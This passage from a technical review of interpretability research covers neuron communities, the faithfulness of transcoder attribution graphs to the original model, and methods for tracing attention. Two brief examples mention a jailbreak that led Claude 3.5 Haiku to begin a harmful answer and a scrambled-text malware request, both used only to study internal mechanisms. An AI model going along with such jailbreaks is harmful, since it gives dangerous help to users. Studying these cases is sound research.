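where $h$ is the neuron's activation. This is a simpler score than RelP. As a check, the team looked for neurons in layer 18 that earlier researchers had linked to arithmetic. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for ordinary addition, and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

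The team kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and counted how often each pair appeared together. A raw count would favour neurons that appear often. If two neurons each appeared on 1% of ten million prompts, independently of each other, they would appear together about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. The team therefore calculated a z-score for each pair, which is the number of standard deviations the count is above the expected number. They connected pairs with a z-score of at least 8, which in this example would require appearing together about 1,250 times.

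To divide the resulting network into groups, or communities, they used the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in a network. It searches for the division that maximises

$$\sum_c \left( e_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2} \right),$$

where $e_c$ is the sum of the z-scores inside community $c$ and $n_c$ is the number of neurons in it. The fraction is the number of pairs, so each pair in a community has a cost of $\gamma$.

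Suppose neurons A and B have a z-score of 300, B and C have 250, and A and C have 60. With $\gamma = 128$, all three score 610 − 384 = 226, more than the 172 for A and B alone. With $\gamma = 256$, all three score −158 and A and B alone score 44, so C is left out. No single value of $\gamma$ suits every mechanism, so the team used six values from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results. They removed 17 neurons that were important on more than 20% of prompts and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

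Neurons can be important on the same prompts without doing a job together, so the team tested each community on ten million new prompts. The tests use KL divergence, which measures how much a change to the model alters its predicted probabilities. If the model was certain of the next token, a KL divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means that it has fallen to about 82%. A community passes on a prompt if, for some set of the layers it covers, all three of these conditions hold:

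- **Community necessity.** Removing only the community's neurons from those layers gives a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency.** Removing all the other neurons from those layers, except the ones that are important almost everywhere, gives a KL divergence of at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity.** Removing the community's neurons as well gives a KL divergence of at least 0.7. Otherwise the layers may hardly matter on that prompt, and the sufficiency result would mean little.

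### Six neurons for "an"

One community helps the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. It has six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. On the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential". Without the six neurons, the top prediction is "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested the community on 8,000 random prompts that ended with the article "an".

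| What they removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All neurons except four that are nearly always important | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All neurons except those four and the six | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, and on most of these prompts the model needed only ten of them to make nearly the same prediction. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. On a few prompts, the prediction hardly changed even without the community. For example, "to give you an" is so often followed by "example" that the model doesn't need a general rule.

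The team then tested every subset of the six neurons on 100 prompts, keeping the four neurons that are nearly always important and still removing everything else in those layers. The neuron in layer 14 alone reduced the KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Adding the neuron from layer 5 reduced it to 0.07, about the same as with all six.

But removing the layer 14 neuron alone hardly changed the prediction, and the same was true of each of the other five. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 together raised the KL divergence to 0.65, and removing the one in layer 12 as well raised it to 2.20. The team calls this "redundant voting". A researcher who ablated the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

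Some communities lack this redundancy. One community of neurons helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the "Delta" in "Delta.exe". Removing a single neuron from this community raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much the communities explain

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed the tests in at least one layer. For each of these prompts, a small group of neurons accounts for what the MLP in some layer contributes at the final token, but this does not necessarily explain the prediction from beginning to end.

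Coverage was 8.7% when a single community had to account for at least four layers at once, and 3.3% when it had to account for at least 12 of the model's 32 layers. When communities were limited to 16 neurons, 6.7% of prompts still had at least one layer explained.

With thousands of communities and many possible sets of layers, some would pass by luck. To estimate how many did, the team shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers the same. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Some of the 2.9% may be due to powerful neurons rather than luck, since one like the copying neuron could make almost any group pass. But most of the real communities' coverage depends on having the right neurons together.

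The same experiment supports Arora and colleagues' objection to choosing neurons by activation. When the team built communities from the most active neurons and ignored gradients, coverage fell to 2.5–2.7%, slightly below the shuffled baseline.

Most of the behaviours they found are simple. The team used GPT-5.6-terra to classify 5,281 communities from one of the six values of $\gamma$:

| Behaviour | Share of covered prompts | Share of communities |
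| --- | --- | --- |
| Completing common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppressing particular tokens | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing split words | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Retrieval and computation include most of what people would call thinking, such as recalling a fact or multiplying numbers. They make up 2.9% of the covered prompts, and the communities from this value of $\gamma$ cover only about 5.7% of all prompts, so retrieval and computation account for fewer than one prompt in 500. Part of this imbalance comes from the data, because ordinary text has many more phrases to complete than numbers to multiply. The team acknowledges that the labels may also be inaccurate or too broad.

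A behaviour without a community might still depend on only a few neurons. The method finds frequent behaviours more easily, and at any one value of $\gamma$ it assigns each neuron to a single community, even if the neuron contributes to several behaviours. It also examines only the final token. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 where they appear, and others may add them at the final token, but the method can find only the second group. It would also miss neurons that recognise Dallas at the word "Dallas", several tokens before the model answers.

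Arora and colleagues' method can trace neurons at earlier tokens, but the circuits it produces are still too large for a person to interpret easily. The team has since developed ADAG, an automated system for grouping the neurons in a circuit and describing what each group does. Better descriptions would help with the 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit that the team did not select. But even this circuit explains only a one-word answer to a short question, and the team already had a good idea of the steps.

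## Whether attribution graphs describe the model or only its replacement

Neurons are parts of the original model, but the features in an attribution graph belong to the transcoders in a replacement model. The graph can therefore describe the replacement accurately and still be wrong about the original. A replacement model is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original. Ameisen and colleagues test this by making the same change inside both models and comparing the effects.

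### The same output by different steps

Many algorithms sort a list correctly, so a sorted list does not show which one a program used. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) applies this point to transcoders. An SAE only has to describe what an activation contains, but a transcoder replaces a computation and can produce the right outputs by a different method than the model uses.

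Olah's example is a network that outputs the absolute value of each number it receives. Two neurons per number are enough, one computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the other $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, using the input $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder now developed an extra feature that recognised $p$ and reproduced it:

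$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The network has nothing like this feature and processes $p$ like any other input. The transcoder learned the feature because training rewards sparsity, and on $p$ one active feature can replace three.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$, and this feature acts alone. On $p$ it outputs (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first input drops to 0.9, the network outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The transcoder makes the three numbers depend on each other, although the network computes them independently.

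Olah calls the note very preliminary. He also argues that transcoders should not go too far wrong, because they have to match the true activations after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step would probably be running the same algorithm.

A harsher criticism, from *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), is that researchers count a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) as faithful when its outputs match the original model's, even though this test cannot distinguish between two mechanisms with the same outputs. This is true of output matching, but Ameisen and colleagues also test their graphs by intervening on the original model.

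The problem also affects circuits that involve no transcoder. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse models, gives four lines of evidence that their pruning method produces unfaithful circuits. It warns against judging circuits only by size and task performance. In toy models small enough to list every candidate circuit, researchers have found several structurally different circuits that all pass the usual tests.

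### What error nodes correct and what they hide

Error nodes make the replacement model match the original exactly on one prompt, but not after an intervention.

Suppose an MLP squares a single number and its transcoder doubles it. If the number is 3, the MLP outputs 9 and the transcoder outputs 6, so the error node adds 3 and the two agree. The error node is a constant, so it still adds 3 when someone changes the input:

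| Input | Original MLP | Transcoder plus error node |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (the prompt) | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 11 |
| 0 (input ablated) | 0 | 3 |

Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected replacement to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less accurate farther away. The comparison is too favorable, because even a first-order Taylor approximation has the right slope at that point. Here the true slope is 6 and the transcoder's is 2, and the error node does not correct the slope.

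Error nodes also interrupt the explanation, since nothing in the graph feeds into them. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asked in scrambled text for malicious software, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active where the answer began, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had caused the refusal. The CLT had probably seen little such text in training. This seriously limits the use of attribution graphs to explain how a model responds to unusual prompts.

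Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Graph completeness measures how much of the immediate input to important nodes comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score counts only the influence that travels from the prompt's tokens to the output without passing through an error node. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B and averaged both scores over 100 prompts. Their best design scored 0.90 for completeness but 0.62 for replacement. Small gaps compound along a path. If each node gets 90% of its input from features or tokens, a path with four steps keeps $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of the influence.

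Researchers calculate both scores from the graph alone, so neither measures mechanistic faithfulness. Zhuo and colleagues compared four designs, and the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest replacement score. It had more active features, so influence could take more paths that avoided error nodes.

### Making the same change in both models

The best general evidence that attribution graphs predict what happens in the original model comes from Ameisen and colleagues' check on 20 prompts, where influence and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse. Influence also predicted how much an ablation would change the output better than a feature's activation or its direct edges did.

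The rank correlation tests only whether the graph orders the effects correctly, not whether it predicts their size. Some of the agreement is also to be expected, since direct effects are almost certain to match when attention is frozen.

In a stricter test, the team applied the same perturbation to the error-corrected replacement and to the original, then compared how the activations of each had changed. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These numbers fit together. If two changes $u$ and $v$ have the same length,

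$$\frac{\lVert u - v\rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2} = 2\,(1 - \cos\theta) = 2\,(1 - 0.8) = 0.4 .$$

So one layer after the perturbation, the replacement seems to get the size of the change about right and its direction roughly right.

The replacement model's errors compound in later layers. Its predictions of the direction of a perturbation's effect get worse gradually, but its predictions of the size can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is responsible. The original model recalculates the normalization factor after a perturbation, while the replacement keeps dividing by the value from before it.

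These results don't necessarily contradict the successful interventions on Dallas and Texas. In their case studies, the researchers usually changed a whole group of features, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and used the intervention layer that gave the largest effect. A graph can correctly show that the Texas features promote "Austin" without predicting how each feature affects every other one.

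### Comparing slopes

If error correction fixes a transcoder's value but not its slope, one remedy is to train it to match the slope too. An MLP has many inputs and outputs, so its slope is a Jacobian matrix. In Olah's toy network, the true Jacobian at $p$ is diagonal, because each output depends only on its own input. The special feature's Jacobian links all three numbers. When Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians,

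$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2 ,$$

the special feature disappeared, though the features for the three numbers remained slightly distorted.

Transcoders for real models match the MLP's Jacobian poorly. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's for Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of this similarity came from features whose input and output directions closely matched those of a single neuron. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. In late layers, the neuron-like features made up more than half of all feature activations.

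This suggests that transcoders imitate an MLP's local behaviour best where they have copied its neurons. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the other features, though, because an MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron. A copy of a neuron is bound to match part of that sum, while a feature that correctly summarises many neurons will match less. Olah also expects superposition to blur the true Jacobian, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

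Shabalin and Piotrowski give a second reason to doubt the other features. They trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts and looked for features that appeared in both. With a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, and nearly half of these were neuron-like. The layer has 20,480 neuron poles. A feature that disappears when the training is repeated may reflect the transcoder more than the model. Most of these results concern per-layer transcoders. The Jacobian also describes only very small changes, while researchers test graphs with large interventions.

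### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

The features of a CLT can write to many layers, which creates another way to be unfaithful. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated it on a two-layer network that they built by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and outputs 1 only if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer compares the numbers in each pair:

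$$m_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad m_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$m_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad m_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer combines the results:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(m_1+m_2+m_3+m_4-1).$$

If $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, then $m_1$ and $m_4$ are 1, the other two are 0, and $y = 1$. If only one pair differs, the intermediate values add up to 1 and $y = 0$.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer features, and none of its second-layer features was ever active. Four of the eight each responded to one of the four inputs that should give 1, then wrote both the intermediate values and the final output. The other four responded to inputs in which a pair matched. The CLT had replaced the network's two-step calculation with a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed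 the network perfectly, but their second-layer features read the intermediate values, as the real second layer does.

The difference matters when someone intervenes on the model. On the input above, setting $m_1$ to zero in the real network changes $y$ from 1 to 0. In the CLT, nothing connects $m_1$ to $y$, so its graph predicts that $y$ will stay at 1. This wrong graph would still get perfect completeness and replacement scores, because the CLT makes no reconstruction errors on these inputs.

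Training favours the shortcut because making an active feature write to another layer adds little or no penalty. A TopK transcoder limits the number of active features, and the extra write doesn't count towards that limit. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Suppose one first-layer feature has an activation of 1 and writes $m_1$ and $m_4$, so its decoder has length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Making it write $y$ as well raises the length by 0.32, to $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, whereas a separate second-layer feature for $y$ would add 1. The tanh in the penalty favours the shortcut further, because it levels off for features that already have a large value.

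The number of features a lookup table needs grows quickly with the complexity of the task. Two pairs of inputs have four combinations that give the output 1, but 20 pairs have about a million, and the table would need a feature for each. Lange and colleagues accept that a CLT for a real model may therefore have to learn more of the intermediate steps.

### Signs of the same bias in language models

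Nobody knows the true circuits of a large language model, so the evidence on whether attribution graphs match them is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

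They also compared graphs for Gemma 2 2B. With a CLT, nearly all the direct contribution to the model's top prediction came from features in the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders every layer contributed about equally. This comparison is weaker evidence, partly because different groups trained the two dictionaries. A CLT that merely removed harmless repetition would also move contributions towards early layers.

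Their most detailed example is the MIT licence, a standard text in open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, one group of features promoted forms of the word "sell" and another promoted present-tense verbs in a list. When the researchers suppressed the second group, the model predicted "selling". The same intervention had a similar effect on a licence they made up, so these features are not specific to the memorised text.

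The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT's graph, which mostly connected the answer to features in the first two layers. Someone who used only the CLT would conclude that the model had simply memorised the licence, rather than combining memory with general knowledge of grammar as the per-layer transcoders suggest. The intervention supports the per-layer account, but Lange and colleagues admit that the CLT could be right about how the model usually completes this text. Olah's toy network suggests that the CLT may also have memorised the licence when the model itself had not, because licences recur constantly in training data and repetition led Olah's transcoder to memorise something that the original network had not.

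Zhuo and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B partly support the predicted bias. Their CLT allows 360 active features per token, an average of 10 for each of the model's 36 layers, and training determines how they are divided among the layers. The third layer received 13.8, although early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation as Lange and colleagues, that early features can write to all later layers with little downside. But the CLT did not move most of its computation into the first layers. The largest share, 14.4, went to layer 16, in the middle of the model, where reconstruction is hardest.

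Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that, in two open cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), the more a feature resembled a neuron, the less it tended to write to later layers, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. In per-layer transcoders, neuron-like features were the ones that matched the MLP's Jacobian, so this result, which they describe as preliminary, casts some doubt on the CLTs' cross-layer connections.

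Lange and colleagues suggest penalising each decoder vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to nine layers is about nine times the penalty for writing to one, instead of three times. One researcher who tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts but not those within the limit. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would also cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 390.

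### When collapsing steps is useful

Ameisen and colleagues had good reason to introduce cross-layer features, because in many models the residual stream grows as it passes through the layers. The model therefore has to keep strengthening a piece of information, or it becomes too weak for later layers to use. Per-layer transcoders represent each repetition as a separate feature, and if one of these features is missing from the dictionary, a researcher cannot trace the chain of features any further back.

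In the Copenhagen analogy, the CLT's graph left out a chain of repeated Copenhagen features. If these only kept the signal strong, the shorter graph omits nothing that a reader needs. But Ameisen and colleagues noticed that in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, after which the city and country features strengthened one another. The CLT's graph showed none of this. If the original model does the same as the per-layer graph, the CLT is unfaithful on this prompt, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

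Lange and colleagues propose distinguishing harmless repetition from a real step by blocking the information that passes from the earlier layer to the later one. The behaviour should survive if both layers were independently adding to the same signal, but break if the later layer was using an intermediate result. The test requires some idea of what that intermediate result is, and a cross-layer transcoder's graph may have removed the evidence for it.

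Whether to use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know which words in a prompt led to an answer may lose little by using one. But the shortcut it takes across layers could hide whether the model reasoned in steps or looked the answer up.

### Features at the cutoff

An ordinary attribution graph assumes that the same features stay active after an intervention. If the intervention changes which features are active, the graph can give the wrong prediction even when every connection is measured perfectly. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied this in TopK SAEs, where the encoder scores every feature and the SAE keeps the $k$ highest positive scores and sets the rest to zero.

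Suppose $k = 2$ and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, so the third is inactive. An intervention lowers the second score to 2.8. The graph predicts activations of 5, 2.8 and 0, but the third feature now outranks the second, so the actual activations are 5, 0 and 2.9. Lowering one score by 0.2 has changed two activations by about 3 each.

Such replacements are common. Li zeroed one feature at a time in five public pairs of SAEs from neighbouring layers. This changed which features were active in the second layer in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the features that became active or inactive accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in activations.

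Li's remedy, the margin graph, predicts the change in every feature's score and then selects the top $k$ again. If $s$ is the list of scores before the intervention, $\widehat{\Delta s}$ the predicted change, $f$ the original activations and $P$ a mask that keeps only the originally active features, the two predictions are

$$\hat f_{\text{ordinary}} = f + P\,\widehat{\Delta s}, \qquad \hat f_{\text{margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(s + \widehat{\Delta s}\big).$$

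On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, the median error fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. For SAEs that use ReLU, whose activations rise smoothly from zero, the ordinary graph's error was already just 0.075.

But the margin graph was worse than the ordinary graph at predicting what the model would do. Li put each graph's predicted activations back into the model and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct form of a verb. The average error was 0.146 logits for the ordinary graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change at all.

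The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct explains this result. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction jumps, although the model's own activation may barely change. The unreconstructed part must then jump the other way to compensate. Li's test kept this part at its old value, so the jump in the reconstruction went into the model uncorrected. Much of the switching between features therefore comes from the SAE's selection rule, not from a change in the model.

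Error nodes in an attribution graph are constants too, so they could cause a similar problem. Li did not test this. The study used TopK SAEs, not CLTs, on Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, and it tested the model's output on one task with one pair of SAEs. The margin graph has limited practical use, because rerunning the model's layer was 3.5 times faster on a GPU for the 48 interventions Li timed.

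Li also compared graphs from SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. When Li wrote one SAE's directions as combinations of the second SAE's, they reproduced 85% of a graph, measured by its squared size. When Li kept only the second SAE's active features, as an ordinary graph does, the figure fell to 47%. Most of the drop came from features just below the cutoff. Two graphs of the same model on the same text can look quite different because of small differences in which features were selected.

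### A failed attempt to explain GPT-2

An unsuccessful project on GPT-2 small illustrates these problems. The researchers reimplemented the circuit discovery method that Samuel Marks and colleagues developed for SAE features. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the model's loss and how much features affect one another. They chose no task in advance and asked whether the resulting graphs explained five ordinary completions.

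They first examined the most important feature just before the output, reasoning that if this feature made no sense, earlier features could not make up for it. They judged that it matched the model's prediction in only two of the five cases. For "Copyright (C", the feature promoted closing brackets, as it should. For "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", where the model's top prediction was "hello", it promoted fragments of computer code.

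The graphs were no clearer further back. For both successful features, the strongest inputs included one that promoted casual exclamations and others whose meaning the researchers could not work out. The researchers could still find individual features with a clear meaning and a sensible effect when ablated, but the connections between features did not explain why the model made its prediction.

Five prompts are too few to show that the method generally fails, and GPT-2 small is an old model. The method also relied on SAE features, which are poorly suited to tracing. The researchers concluded that circuits probably need features that span several layers, and cited the CLT's account of addition as a success. That solution has a risk, though, because the ability to span layers also let the CLT skip a real step in Lange and colleagues' toy network.

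### What graphs of neurons avoid

Neurons are part of the model, so using them avoids the problems that come from training a replacement, including the error terms that Arora and colleagues count as a drawback of learned features. A neuron can't memorise something the model hasn't, or skip a step the model takes.

The advantage is complete only if the graph includes every neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs from the most active neurons on each token. With 10 to 100 active units, these graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs from Google's Gemma Scope, a widely used family of transcoders, but not lower than graphs from the TopK transcoders the researchers tested. The missing influence comes from neurons they left out, which they can go back and examine, unlike an error node.

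Graphs of neurons share the other main problem of approximating a nonlinear model with a linear one. Both kinds of graph usually freeze attention and normalization, and graphs that use relevance patching (RelP) also freeze part of each neuron's SiLU.

Suppose a neuron has a gate sum of 3 and an up sum of 2. RelP freezes the factor $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$. If an intervention lowers the gate sum to −1, the linear approximation gives an activation of 0.95 × (−1) × 2 = −1.9. The true activation is −0.54, because the factor falls to $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$. RelP can therefore be reasonable for small changes on the original prompt but wrong about a large ablation, even though every node is a real part of the model.

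Arora and colleagues measured faithfulness and completeness on the unmodified model, so their scores show that they chose a good set of neurons. To check whether each connection has the strength the graph gives it, they would also need to change one neuron and measure the effect on the next.

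## Attention and suppressed features, which the graphs leave out

An attribution graph can miss the step a researcher most wants to understand, even if every edge in it is accurate. The usual graph does not explain why the model attended to one earlier token rather than another. It also contains only active features, so it cannot show that the model gave an answer because something switched a feature off.

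### Where a head looks and what it moves

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head makes two calculations. The first determines where the head looks. The head multiplies the residual stream at the current position, $r_q$, by one matrix to get a query, and the residual stream at each available position, $r_k$, by another to get a key. The dot product of a query and a key is an attention score. If $W_{QK}$ combines the two matrices, then, leaving aside a scaling factor,

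$$s_{qk} = r_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_k, \qquad A_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{qj}}} .$$

The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The other calculation determines what the head moves. It uses a value matrix and an output matrix, which $W_{OV}$ combines:

$$o_q = \sum_k A_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, r_k .$$

Researchers call these two halves the QK circuit and the OV circuit. An attribution graph treats $A_{qk}$ as a constant, so it includes the OV circuit and leaves out the QK circuit. If three tokens have scores of 4, 1 and 1, the first gets 91% of the attention. If one feature supplies 3 of the first token's 4 points, removing it from the real model would cut that token's share to 33%. In the graph, the share would stay at 91%. A feature that affects only the score has no edge in the graph.

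Lindsey and colleagues found a case where freezing attention changed the result of an experiment. A jailbreak had led Claude 3.5 Haiku to start a harmful answer, and the graph suggested that features for the start of a new sentence helped it break off with "However". When the researchers suppressed these features with attention frozen, the model mostly refused without writing "However" first. When they let attention change too, the model kept complying.

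### Two graphs that miss the main step

Ameisen and colleagues concentrated on prompts where attention was not the interesting part. They found that leaving out attention made their graphs essentially useless on many other prompts.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" and to the output. These edges show only that the model wrote "Sally" because the name was in the text, not why it picked out that token.

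Researchers had already explained this behaviour in two-layer attention-only models. In the first layer, a "previous token" head copies information about each token to the next one, so the position of "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came before it. In the second layer, an induction head at the second "Aunt" forms a query that matches positions preceded by "Aunt", so it attends to "Sally" and copies the name. The matching happens in the QK circuit, so a graph with frozen attention omits it. Ameisen and colleagues accept that one could see their method as a step backwards on this example.

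The other example is a question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model correctly answers B. In the graph, the answer comes from the token "B" and from a feature that is active on text after "(B)". The graph doesn't explain why the model chose 1945 over the other years. The researchers looked further and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed they were crucial to the answer.

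### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Four months later, the same group at Anthropic published a partial repair. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use SAEs to write the residual stream at both positions as a sum of features. If $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the feature activations at the query and key positions, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' directions, the score becomes

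$$s_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j\,\big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

Each term corresponds to a pair of features, one at each position. If a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3 and the number in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs per head, so researchers rank the pairs by the size of their contribution and examine the largest.

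They also need to know which heads to examine. If two transcoder features are five layers apart and each layer has 32 heads, information can pass through one head or none at every layer, which gives $33^5$, or about 39 million, paths. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by putting SAE features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$, which they call its head loading, is then

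$$f_s\, f_t\,\big(d_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, d_s\big)\,A^{h}_{ts} .$$

The drawback is that the original MLPs again lie between the features, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve. The team also tried replacing the attention layers or adding features to their outputs, but in both cases errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward had high scores because they gave higher scores to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", only where the relevant heads computed their keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, because other heads began to compensate. When they froze the attention of those other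 heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

The first step of induction matched the textbook version less closely. The heads that moved information from "Aunt" to "Sally" mainly paired features for first names with features for titles such as "Mr." or "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues had not yet examined the role of position, which must matter when a text mentions more than one aunt.

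For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when other features indicated that a multiple-choice answer was due. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and activating them on another option changed the model's answer. The researchers could not fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs coming from other tokens.

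The method is most persuasive where its results contradicted the team's expectations. Asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes"; asked whether it is red, the model answers "No". The researchers expected the model to recall a banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. "Concordance" heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and "discordance" heads did so when they did not. The answers differed because different heads carried the information from "banana". The features on "banana" that fed into the answer also differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries was enough to change "Yes" to "No".

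The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. They compared the 5 with a feature for numbers five apart. The team again saw no clear sign that the model first worked out the sum.

How much attention a token gets depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. A token with a score of 4 gets 91% of the attention if two others each score 1, but only a third if they also score 4. The method gives the scores for every position, including negative contributions, but researchers still have to work out by hand which other tokens matter most.

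### What a head does on other prompts

A pair of features that explains a head's attention on one prompt may not explain what the head does in general. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined the head that selects multiple-choice answers on a wide range of text. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to attend to content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as the right label in a sentiment task. In the residual stream, the "correct answer" feature is nearly at right angles to the features for other kinds of relevant content, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general function, but they haven't described it precisely enough to test.

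Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku clearly has several functions. Earlier work found that it helps measure the width of a line of text. It also attends between the parts of long words and between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs correctly described the individual years examined and suggested a rule that should apply from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried every year, however, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

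A third head attends to things that don't belong. The team wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, when one of them was not. From the country's name, the head attended most to the foreign city in 98% of the sentences, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The average cosine similarity between a country's query and its own cities' keys was −0.47, compared with about zero for cities elsewhere. So the head finds the foreign city by suppressing attention to the others, and a list of positive contributions would miss this main mechanism.

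In a text about Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features for Zambia at that position. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Someone who looked only at which tokens attended to which could not have explained this.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space that queries and keys share into a few low-dimensional parts that people can interpret, and attributes high attention scores to queries and keys that align within a part. This allows a concept to occupy several dimensions, which seems sensible given how many kinds of content the answer-selection head treats alike.

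### Replacing the attention layers

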